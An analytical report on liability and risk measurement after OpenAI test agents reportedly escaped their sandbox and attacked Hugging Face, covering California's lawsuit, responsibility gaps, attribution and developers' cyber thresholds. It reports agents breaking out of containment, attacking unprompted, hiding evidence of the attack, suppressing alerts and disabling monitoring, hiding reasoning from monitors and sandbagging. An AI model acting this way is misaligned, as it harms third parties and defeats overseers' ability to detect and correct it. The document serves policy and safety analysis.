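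The doctrine of innocent agency does not cover undirected attacks because it requires a guilty person who acts through the intermediary. At Hugging Face, the people who instructed the agents had ordered something other than the break-in. Many agents recognised that the break-in was forbidden, which would make a human intermediary an offender in their own right, but no such offence exists for software.

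The legal scholar Gabriel Hallevy proposed in *The Criminal Liability of Artificial Intelligence Entities* (2010) that a programmer or user could be liable for an offence they did not intend if they should have foreseen it as a natural and probable consequence of what they did. But a programmer who was merely negligent would be liable only if the law already punishes negligence for that offence. Negligent access is not a crime under the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, so legislators would have to create a new offence to cover it.

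Responsibility can be disputed in court even when a user directs the agent. Mondaq's *How 2 Tech Statutes Are Being Applied to Agentic AI* describes a case in which Amazon accuses the AI company Perplexity of violating the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act through Comet, a browser with a built-in agent. Amazon says it repeatedly told Perplexity that automated access was prohibited, and that Perplexity then updated Comet to get around Amazon's technical barriers. Perplexity objects that Comet acts at its user's direction. A developer could not make that argument about an attack that no user directed.

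### California's lawsuit

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November 2026. According to Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*, it is the first lawsuit by a state over the attacks. His office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* names the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC as defendants, along with up to 100 parties whom the state may identify later.

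California makes two claims against OpenAI. The first is under its Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The state alleges that OpenAI misled the public about how safely it developed and tested its models, and that it allowed agents to enter other organisations' systems without permission. The second claim is public nuisance, which concerns harm to a community or a considerable number of people. International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports the state's argument that the potential harm from unsafe testing outweighs its social value.

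As California frames them, neither claim depends on anyone having intended the break-in. The state alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. It also alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped. In NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026), Bonta compares the company's duty to that of a manufacturer of "a car or a toy", saying the law bars anyone from building or testing things that can hurt people without proper safeguards.

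Several state attorneys general had made a similar argument in August. In a letter published by the Iowa Attorney General's Office (2026), they objected that OpenAI had turned off its usual safeguards and never confirmed that the test environment was isolated.

Some of the evidence for this view comes from OpenAI, which admitted after the attack that it had not monitored its agents in ways its own researchers considered important, according to NPR. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports an allegation that OpenAI had warned of AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade. Such a general warning is weaker evidence than the missed signs in June, which concerned the same agents and the same test.

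Bonta called the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents", but the more than 80 alleged incidents are losses of control during testing, not attacks. The complaint also accuses OpenAI of withholding details. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) quotes a passage in which the state says that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted communications.

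In a reply printed by CBS News, OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, objected that the state seemed to be targeting one company for a problem that all the leading developers had found. He said OpenAI took misalignment seriously and would keep working with the attorney general. The Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) lists steps he said the company had taken, including strengthening safeguards and publishing technical and independent reports.

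Pusateri's point about other laboratories is a weak defence against the charge that the problem was foreseeable, though it may be a fair complaint about selective enforcement. If every major developer has identified a problem, OpenAI could have expected it. A common practice can also be unreasonable. In 1932 a US appeals court held a tugboat owner liable for barges lost in a storm because its two tugs had no working radios to receive weather reports, although few tugs carried them at the time. That was a negligence case, so it would not bind a court deciding the claims against OpenAI.

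California wants the court to order safer testing and make OpenAI give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. It also seeks a penalty of $2,500 against each defendant for every violation. If each of 80 incidents counted as one violation by both named defendants, the penalties would total $400,000, which is trivial for a company of OpenAI's size. The total could be far larger if the court counted a violation for each person a misleading statement reached. An order to change how OpenAI tests its models would probably matter more than either sum.

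These are all allegations, and no court has ruled on them. Bonta repeated his accusations in a newsletter on 22 November, but Reuters' *California AG Bonta filed lawsuit against OpenAI over model security, public safety* mentions no further filing.

California is relying on old and very general laws, although it has a new one for advanced AI. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* points out that the new law did not require OpenAI to report the attack, because it defines a loss of control as a reportable incident only if it causes death or bodily injury.

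### Matthias's responsibility gap

The philosopher Andreas Matthias anticipated the problem in *The responsibility gap* (2004). His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. It is fair to hold someone responsible for what a machine does only if they can predict and control its behaviour well enough.
2. A machine that learns changes its behaviour through experience, in ways that its maker and its operator cannot predict.
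3. For some of the machine's actions, therefore, nobody has enough control to be responsible.
4. Society must either give up such machines or accept that nobody can fairly answer for some of the harm they do.

Matthias was writing about much simpler systems, but the second step of the argument describes the agents at Hugging Face well. OpenAI could not have predicted that they would invent a message board, misjudge how the test was scored and then attack another company to learn more.

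California's theory challenges the first step. The complaint describes OpenAI's models as systems that "do not behave predictably", then calls the attack foreseeable. Both can be true. A tiger's keeper can't predict whom it will bite or when, but knows that it may bite someone if it escapes, and can control the cage. Likewise, OpenAI did not need to foresee an attack on Hugging Face to know that its test environment had to contain agents trained to hack, and their unpredictability made the case for containment stronger.

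A standard economic test of negligence makes this more precise. Suppose a precaution costs B and lowers the probability of an accident from p₀ to p₁, and an accident would cause a loss of L. Leaving out the precaution is negligent if

B < (p₀ − p₁) × L

Suppose, for illustration, that better isolation costs $300,000 a year and cuts the annual chance of an escape from 10 to 2 per cent. If an escape would cost its victims $10 million, the isolation prevents an expected loss of $800,000 a year (0.08 × $10 million). That is more than the isolation costs, so a developer that does without it is negligent. The developer can make this calculation without knowing who the victims would be or what the agents would do to them.

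If the state's account of the missed warnings is right, people had the information and the power to stop the test before the attack, so the Hugging Face case has no responsibility gap in the sense that matters for this lawsuit. OpenAI's own report supports much of that account, but the court must decide whether the company's conduct was unlawful.

### Where a gap could remain

Matthias's argument is stronger when the developer has been careful. In the invented example, a 2 per cent chance of escape remains even after the developer pays for isolation, with an expected loss of $200,000 a year. If removing that risk would cost $500,000, the developer is not negligent for declining to do so, and the victims bear the loss. Strict liability would fill this gap by making the developer pay regardless of fault, as many legal systems do for keepers of dangerous animals.

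The gap could widen as agents become harder to supervise. According to the complaint, as reported by the Associated Press, OpenAI disclosed in October 2026 that its internal agents could suppress alerts and disable monitoring. A month later, the company published research finding that more capable models are harder to supervise. If no affordable precaution would have prevented an attack, a developer could truthfully say that it hadn't neglected one that would. A court would then have to decide whether the developer should have run the agents at all. That is still a human choice, but it is much harder to judge than a failure to investigate an alarm.

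Responsibility can also be divided so that nobody has much of it. Suppose one company releases a model's weights, a volunteer writes a harness, and a shop owner combines them and tells the resulting agent to find more customers. The agent then breaks into a competitor's website. The company can't monitor private copies, the volunteer never meets the shop owner, and the shop owner has no technical knowledge. Each may have acted fairly reasonably. Strict liability could still make one of them pay, but the shop owner may have no money and the volunteer may be anonymous.

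The most persuasive argument for a responsibility gap concerns blame. In *Robots, law and the retribution gap* (2016), the legal philosopher John Danaher argues that people want to punish a wrongdoer who deserves it, and that when robots cause harm there may be no such wrongdoer. A human team could go to prison for an intrusion as sustained and deliberate as the attack on Hugging Face. California's most serious allegations against OpenAI are that it knowingly tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards and misled the public about it. Even if both allegations are true, nobody is guilty of the intrusion itself.

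No court order can close that gap, but it may not need closing. A company that compensates the victims and fixes its testing has done most of what they can reasonably want. The greater danger is that people angry about a deliberate attack will blame whichever engineer happened to start the test.

### Civilians who launch agents in wartime

In an armed conflict, responsibility for an attack can determine whom an army may lawfully kill. The law of war protects civilians from attack "unless and for such time as" they take a direct part in the fighting. The International Committee of the Red Cross's *Interpretive Guidance on the Notion of Direct Participation in Hostilities* (2009) sets out an influential but non-binding test. Under it, a civilian takes a direct part if their act is likely to cause enough harm, would cause it directly, and is meant to support one side against the other.

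Harm normally counts as direct only if the act causes it in a single step. Planting and detonating a bomb is direct participation, but only assembling it in a workshop is not. Harm can still be direct when it occurs later or far away, as with a mine or a remote computer attack.

By June 2026 legal scholars were discussing civilians who launch agents that make their own operational choices. Suppose a volunteer tells an agent to disrupt the enemy's army, and over three weeks the agent searches for weaknesses, picks a fuel depot and disables its pumps. If launching the agent is like setting a timer on a bomb, the volunteer caused the harm directly and can lose a civilian's protection from attack. If the agent's choice of the depot counts as a separate step, the volunteer is more like someone who builds a bomb for others to plant, and keeps that protection, even though no other person made a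 decision after the launch.

The comparison with a timer seems better where the volunteer wanted this kind of harm, because the agent's choices only fill in the details. It is weaker where the instruction was vague and the result surprising. In either case, it is also unclear how long the volunteer's participation lasts, since typing the instruction takes a minute but the agent works for three weeks. If participation ends with the typing, the enemy can almost never lawfully target the volunteer. If it lasts as long as the agent runs, the volunteer could be a lawful target while asleep at home, perhaps having forgotten about the agent.

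If an agent attacked the same depot without anyone directing it to, no civilian would have participated in the attack. An owner who had asked the agent only to complete a spreadsheet would have done nothing meant to support either side.

### States and attribution

Under articles on state responsibility that the UN's International Law Commission completed in 2001, a state is responsible for the acts of its officials even when they exceed their instructions. The articles were written with people in mind, but the rule suggests that an intelligence service could not escape responsibility by arguing that its AI agent had strayed from the target. A state is responsible for an operation by private hackers only if it instructed, directed or controlled the operation. If the hackers' AI agent chooses its own victims, the state's link to the attack is weaker, because the state may have had no part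 in the choice.

Victims must first find out whose agent attacked them. Investigators often identify human intruders by their habits. Anthropic attributed the 2025 campaign to China partly because the operators took lunch breaks and observed Chinese holidays. An agent does neither, and one that uses a public framework and a widely available model behaves much like anyone else's. The language of an agent's files can also mislead investigators. For example, a chatbot may have written the Russian comments in exploit_agent.

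An AI agent can make it much harder to identify who is behind an attack by making some clues uninformative. Under Bayes' rule, investigators start with the odds that a particular group is responsible and multiply them by a likelihood ratio for each independent clue, which is how much more probable the clue is if the group did it than if someone else did. Suppose the odds start at 1 to 9, a probability of 10 per cent, and that working hours, language and choice of tools each have a ratio of 4. The odds become 64 to 9, or 88 per cent. If an agent makes the hours and language uninformative, each of those ratios falls to 1, and the odds rise only to 4 to 9, or 31 per cent.

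Agents also leave evidence that human intruders do not, because the company hosting the model may have a full record of the attack and the account behind it. Anthropic found the espionage campaign through such records. Attackers can avoid leaving this evidence by running a private copy of the model or using stolen access, so the records will mostly help catch less careful attackers.

### Deterrence

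Threats of punishment work on people who expect to be caught and have something to lose. In a simple model, a threat deters a delegated attack if

q × F > G

where q is the chance that investigators identify the attacker, F is the cost of the punishment to the attacker and G is the expected gain. If the use of agents cuts q from 30 to 10 per cent, the punishment must be three times as severe to have the same effect. Many attackers live in countries that will not extradite them, so making the punishment more severe may not be possible.

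When no person directs an attack, there is no attacker for the law to threaten. The agents at Hugging Face did respond to the prospect of a penalty, but that penalty was a failing score, and they tried to hide the evidence. Legal threats can still influence developers and owners, who decide how to train, contain and monitor agents. These threats deter carelessness, so they reduce attacks only as far as care can prevent them.

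Such threats can also discourage a company from looking for incidents, because each one it finds may become evidence against it. California's figure of more than 80 incidents came from OpenAI itself. In September OpenAI published a framework for disclosing incidents, which Reuters quotes as favouring transparency "even when significance is uncertain", but a company can abandon a voluntary policy when it becomes expensive. A legal duty to report incidents, with penalties for concealment, would reduce this problem.

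A government might retaliate against another state for an attack that nobody ordered. Even Hugging Face, with its detailed records, assumed that someone wanted to attack it, and a government under attack would have to decide faster, perhaps with less information. It could also make the opposite error and excuse a state that ordered an attack but blamed a runaway agent. Holding states responsible for every agent they operate would remove that excuse, but it would not cover privately operated agents. A victim of a private agent could argue that states must not knowingly let others use their territory to harm another state, a principle that the International Court of Justice affirmed in 1949. However, governments disagree about how far this principle binds them in cyberspace, and it would not apply to a state that did not know about the agent.

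## How can risk be measured when no human is being helped?

Developers have to decide whether a model is safe enough to train or release before any attack happens, whereas courts judge attacks afterwards. For misuse, developers have usually tried to estimate uplift, meaning how much a model would help a person cause harm. Uplift is a suitable measure as long as the person does some of the work. It doesn't cover how many attacks people will launch once attacks take little effort or money, or how often agents will attack without being asked.

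### Where the uplift formula stops working

The formula compares a person's chance of success with AI to the same person's chance with existing tools. Suppose an agent working alone breaks into a certain kind of network 30 per cent of the time, and three people each ask it to do so but give it no help.

| Person (all figures invented) | With existing tools | With the agent | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
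| Complete beginner | 0.00 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Moderately skilled criminal | 0.04 | 0.30 | 0.26 |
| Skilled intruder | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.05 |

The agent succeeds equally often for everyone, so differences in uplift come entirely from what each person could have done without it. For the beginner, uplift equals the agent's success rate, so a researcher could measure it by testing the agent alone.

In an undirected attack, no person is trying to break in, so the formula has no one whose chances with and without AI help it could compare. We can still compare a world where the agents run with one where they don't. If OpenAI had not run its hacking test in July 2026, its agents would not have attacked Hugging Face that month. The baseline for such an attack is zero, so all the expected harm counts as added risk.

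### Expected harm from delegated attacks

When a person sets the harmful goal, the expected harm in a year is

expected harm = A × n × p × L

A is the number of people or groups willing to attack, n is the number of attempts each makes, p is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and L is the average loss from a success. The next table applies the formula to one kind of data theft, again with invented figures.

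| Factor | Before agents | With agents | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Willing actors (A) | 1,000 | 1,500 | × 1.5 |
| Attempts per actor (n) | 50 | 500 | × 10 |
| Chance of success (p) | 0.04 | 0.05 | × 1.25 |
| Loss per success (L) | $20,000 | $8,000 | × 0.4 |
| Expected harm per year | $40 million | $300 million | × 7.5 |

The average loss falls because attackers can now go after smaller victims. An uplift study would show a rise of one percentage point in the chance of success. An analyst who changed only that factor would expect the harm to rise from $40 million to $50 million, and would miss the other $250 million of the increase.

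Uplift studies fix the other factors by design, so a better one would not solve this. Researchers assign every participant to attack, so they don't learn how many people would choose to. They also set the number of attempts, and nobody loses any money. Evidence about those factors has to come from other sources, such as AI companies' usage logs for the number of attempts and insurance claims for the losses. Willingness is the hardest to observe, because people who decide against a crime leave no record.

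The formula also requires a separate calculation for each kind of attacker. Suppose the "before" column included ten experts in addition to its 1,000 actors, and each expert attempted ten operations a year, succeeded 60 per cent of the time, and caused a loss of $1 million with each success. The experts would cause $60 million of expected harm a year, more than all the other actors together. Averaging the two groups before multiplying would hide how much of the harm comes from the experts.

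### Expected harm from undirected attacks

For undirected attacks, the number of agent runs replaces the number of willing people:

expected harm = R × r × p × L

R is the number of runs in a year, and r is the share of runs in which an agent starts an attack that nobody authorized. As before, p is the chance that the attack succeeds and L is the loss if it does. Suppose a developer replaces a model with one that is better behaved, more skilled and more popular.

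| Factor (all figures invented) | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Runs (R) | 1,000,000 | 4,000,000 |
| Rate of unsanctioned attacks (r) | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 20,000 |
| Chance of success (p) | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Loss per success (L) | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| Successful attacks per year | 10 | 60 |
| Expected harm per year | $5 million | $30 million |

The new model attacks half as often per run but causes six times as much harm. A developer's report that gave only the lower attack rate would be accurate but misleading.

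Uplift studies measure neither R nor r. Tests of an agent working alone, or of the barriers around it, can estimate p. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes how the company has teams of its strongest models continuously try to reach the internet or escape their test environment. Such an exercise shows how often an agent gets out when told to try, but not how often it would try unprompted.

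Attacks can also be hard to count when many agents take part in one. About 700 agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face. An analyst who counted each agent as a separate attack, and assigned the full loss to each, would overstate the harm about 700-fold.

### Why 10 in 122 is not the rate

AISI's exercise with seven models does not give a realistic value for r, for several reasons. Agents took unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. With a million runs a year, that rate would imply about 82,000 attacks, which is far too high to take seriously.

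The figure counts actions that may fall well short of an attack, and it also pools seven different models. If each model had about 17 runs, all ten cases could have come from one model that misbehaved in more than half its runs while the other six never did, and the pooled rate would not describe any of them. The rate also depends heavily on which safeguards are on, as OpenAI's rerun of ExploitGym showed.

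The choice of tasks may matter most. Suppose 1 per cent of a million runs involve an impossible task, and agents attack in 1 in 100 of those runs but only 1 in 100,000 of the rest. The 10,000 impossible runs produce 100 attacks, and the other 990,000 produce about 10. A tester who used only impossible tasks would estimate r at 1 in 100, about 90 times the true overall rate. The confidence interval around AISI's figure accounts for chance in a small sample, but not for any of these differences.

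A usable estimate would need a clear definition of an attack and a large random sample of ordinary runs, with separate results for each model and set of safeguards. Until recently OpenAI could not have drawn such a sample from its own research, because it had not monitored all the training and other runs in which models used tools, as it acknowledges in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026). It now requires monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools, for every model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. Counting attacks this way takes a lot of computation, since OpenAI estimates that monitoring uses roughly 20 per cent as much as the runs being monitored.

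### Three study designs

The classic uplift trial compares **a human with AI against a human alone**, like the one with 153 novices in biology. Meta ran a cyber version for *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). The 62 volunteers, half of them experienced in hacking, first tried a hacking challenge with only the internet, then a different one of similar difficulty with the internet and Llama 3. Neither the experts nor the novices did significantly better with the model.

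A trial of this kind can show whether a tool helps a certain group at a certain task. In Meta's trial, everyone used the model second, so practice could have improved the second result and tiredness could have worsened it. The trial also tested a 2024 model that mainly gave advice, so it provides little evidence about people who hand the whole job to an agent.

In agent-alone tests, no human helps the agent after the start, so the result estimates p for an agent in a particular harness on a particular network. Liu and colleagues used this design for both of their routes to harm, including the one they call uplift. Lin and colleagues' contest compares an agent with skilled people, but it doesn't measure uplift, which is how much better those people would have done with the agent.

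Testing an agent with a novice supervisor comes closest to a delegated attack by an unskilled criminal. The test needs three groups: novices with existing tools, agents alone, and agents supervised by novices. If their success rates are 0.02, 0.30 and 0.35, the novice's uplift is 0.33, but supervision adds only 0.05 to what the agent achieves alone. The cheaper test of the agent alone would then have been a good approximation. If the supervised rate were 0.60, that test would understate it by half. The supervised rate could also be lower than 0.30, because a novice may stop an agent that would have succeeded.

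The published evidence on novices with hacking agents is mostly anecdotal. The Anthropic engineers who asked Mythos Preview to produce an exploit overnight had no formal security training, but they worked at an AI company, and there was no comparison group. The hints that helped Lin and colleagues' agent came from researchers who already knew the answers.

| Design | What it can establish | What it leaves out |
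|---|---|---|
| Human with AI against human alone | The change in p for a given group of people | Willingness, number of attempts, real losses |
| Agent alone | The agent's p on a given target | What a supervisor adds; whether anyone would launch the attack |
| Agent with a novice supervisor | How much the person still contributes | Willingness, number of attempts, real losses |

In all three designs, someone tells the person or the agent to attack, so none of them can estimate r. Estimating r requires a test where an attack is possible but nobody has asked for one.

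### Capability and propensity

Capability is what a system can do when it tries, and propensity is how often it tries in given circumstances. In the formula for undirected attacks, p depends on capability and r is a propensity.

Measuring capability and measuring propensity call for opposite test conditions. To measure capability, a tester needs the model's best performance. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, developers' policies share the intention not to underestimate a model's full capabilities. OpenAI's policy is to test with the strongest settings, the best available harness and a version of the model that hardly ever refuses, and to treat the result as a lower limit on what attackers might achieve. To measure propensity in ordinary use, a tester has to leave the usual safeguards and instructions in place. ExploitGym was a capability test, but it also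 gave OpenAI unplanned evidence about propensity, under conditions its customers don't normally face.

A new model can be more capable yet attack less often. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a test that added honeypots, tempting targets in the surrounding security systems, to the hardest ExploitGym tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol, without production safeguards, attacked the honeypots in 56 per cent of tests. GPT-6 Astra never did, although it was much better at writing exploits.

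AISI's simulated supply-chain test gave the opposite ranking, with Astra completing unrequested attacks far more often than Sol. Every completed attack requires an attempt, so Astra's attempt rate in that test was at least 29.2 per cent, compared with zero in OpenAI's test. AISI tested a pre-release version of Astra, and the two tests created different incentives to misbehave. OpenAI had also focused on training Astra to respect security restrictions, and a model may do best in tests that resemble the incident its developer was trying to prevent. A single propensity score for Astra would therefore mean very little without a description of the situation in which it was measured.

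A model that attempts no attacks in testing may still attempt many in use. If it makes no attempt in N independent tests, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/N, at 95 per cent confidence. A hundred tests without an attempt would be compatible with a rate of 3 per cent, or 30,000 attempts in a million similar runs.

Testers also have to notice the attempts. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports a simulation with more than 54,000 of the company's internal coding tasks, in which Astra received roughly half as many flags as Sol for more serious misaligned behaviour. That sample is large enough to be useful, since an attack rate of 1 in 10,000 would produce about five cases. But Astra is better than Sol at controlling its written reasoning, and less likely to put anything incriminating there. If, to use invented figures, monitors caught 80 per cent of Sol's misbehaviour and 40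 per cent of Astra's, Astra would get half as many flags without behaving any better. Most of OpenAI's evidence that Astra can evade monitoring comes from tests in which the company told it to do so. Still, OpenAI can't tell from the number of flags how much Astra improved unless it also knows how many cases its monitors missed.

Propensity can distort tests of capability too. A model may deliberately do badly, which researchers call sandbagging, and Astra could do this undetected when OpenAI pushed it to. A model's propensities may also shift after small changes in training. Liu and colleagues found that making 1 to 5 per cent of the training data misleading was enough to make models dishonest in unrelated areas. Developers therefore have a reason to measure propensity again after every round of training, even though so little data would presumably have much less effect on a model's skill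 at hacking.

### What developers' cyber thresholds measure

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two levels of dangerous capability, High and Critical. The High level for biology uses a standard uplift test. A model reaches it if it gives novices meaningful help in creating a known threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. Fixing the date keeps the baseline from rising as new models become "existing tools".

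The cyber levels contain no such comparison. A model reaches High if it "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations". OpenAI's examples are automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets, and automating the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws. A model with tools reaches Critical if it can do either of two things. The first is to find and exploit zero-day flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human intervention. The second, which is almost a definition of a delegated attack, is to devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets "given only a high level desired goal".

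The critical commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects that the High level requires automation, although AI might give human attackers a massive boost before it automates anything. OpenAI's wording introduces automation with "including", so a tool that removed a bottleneck in another way could also qualify. Still, moving too far from measuring uplift is risky, because a model could make skilled intruders twice as fast while failing every test of whether it can attack on its own.

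The same commentary describes cyber misuse as relatively low-stakes for models that a company hosts, because small-scale misuse would probably be discovered first and the company could then withdraw the model. This argument depends on somebody noticing the misuse, and OpenAI did not notice its own agents' attack on Hugging Face while it was happening.

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework has moved in the other direction. Its first version, in May 2024, had separate cyber levels for autonomy and enablement. A model reached the autonomy level if it could fully automate opportunistic attacks on weakly defended organisations, which is close to what agents did to online shops in 2026. It reached the enablement level if it could let an amateur carry out sophisticated and severe attacks. The February 2025 version kept the autonomy level but replaced enablement with uplift, meaning enough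 help with high-impact attacks to cut their cost by a factor of ten or more. In September 2025 Google DeepMind dropped the autonomy level and redefined uplift as enough help to cause additional expected harm on a severe scale.

Expected harm is a better measure than the chance of success because it can include more attackers and more attempts, but the wording still assumes that someone receives the help. Google DeepMind covers models that act against their developers under separate "instrumental reasoning" levels, which concern whether a model could undermine human control.

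Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of October 2024 listed cyber operations as a capability that needed further investigation, but set no formal threshold for it. The policy described the concern as models that could significantly enhance or automate sophisticated, destructive attacks. Anthropic has revised the policy several times since.

| Framework and version | Cyber threshold | What it measures |
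|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | High | Mainly independent action |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Critical | Independent action |
| Google DeepMind, May 2024 | Autonomy | Independent action |
| Google DeepMind, May 2024 | Enablement | Help to an amateur |
| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Autonomy | Independent action |
| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Uplift | Help to attackers, as a saving in cost |
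| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Uplift | Help to attackers, as added expected harm |
| Anthropic, October 2024 | No formal threshold | Concern about both help and independent action |

None of these thresholds measures propensity. OpenAI considers it later, when choosing safeguards. It assesses malicious users and misaligned models separately. For misaligned models, it accepts several kinds of evidence, such as evidence that the model reliably follows instructions or that it can't access anything it could damage. OpenAI also lists some propensities, including sandbagging and undermining safeguards, for further research.

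This order is defensible because capability changes less from one situation to another than behaviour does, and because capability limits the harm a model could do if it behaved worse than expected. But a capability threshold can give too little warning. Astra was the first model that OpenAI placed at Critical, so neither of the models that attacked Hugging Face had reached that level.

The thresholds also concern very large harms. OpenAI's framework defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The invented $300 million a year from data theft is far below that, as is everything the agents are known to have done at Hugging Face.

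### Astra and the framework after Hugging Face

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that its model Astra had reached Critical. It confirmed the rating on 1 September and released the model two days later, with its most advanced cyber abilities restricted.

The evidence OpenAI published for the rating concerns capability. Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can write exploits for known flaws. OpenAI worried that the model had seen some of the answers in training, so it built a newer test from 20 serious flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. Astra did much better than Sol on this test and used two previously unknown flaws. In expert-led tests, it also found new flaws in a well-defended browser and operating system and turned them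 into working attacks. The threshold requires exploits in "many" critical systems, but the published examples cover only a few.

OpenAI used almost exactly the criteria of April 2025, although it had expected then to update the framework before any model reached Critical. It had also promised to halt development of any model that did until it had specified safeguards that met a Critical standard. In August it paused some of Astra's training for two weeks and delayed its largest planned run until the 28th, while continuing smaller-scale work under stricter controls. OpenAI judged the resulting safeguards sufficient, but it had not first published a general standard that outsiders could use to check them.

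After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI promised to "evolve" its Preparedness Framework, and Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that a rewrite was under way. In May, OpenAI (2026) had explained how its practices fit new laws in California and the European Union, and had kept the framework as the foundation. OpenAI does not appear to have published a replacement by 18 November, when it gave a new account of its safeguards.

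OpenAI's practices have changed more than its published thresholds. The company now wants stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from late September, proposes structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Ideally this would amount to a safety case, a structured argument from evidence that a risk is acceptably low, as used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI was still working on a framework to codify the idea.

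A safety case could set a limit on r as well as on capability. Showing with 95 per cent confidence that a model attacks in fewer than one run in a million would take about three million representative runs without an attack, and monitors good enough to have detected one.
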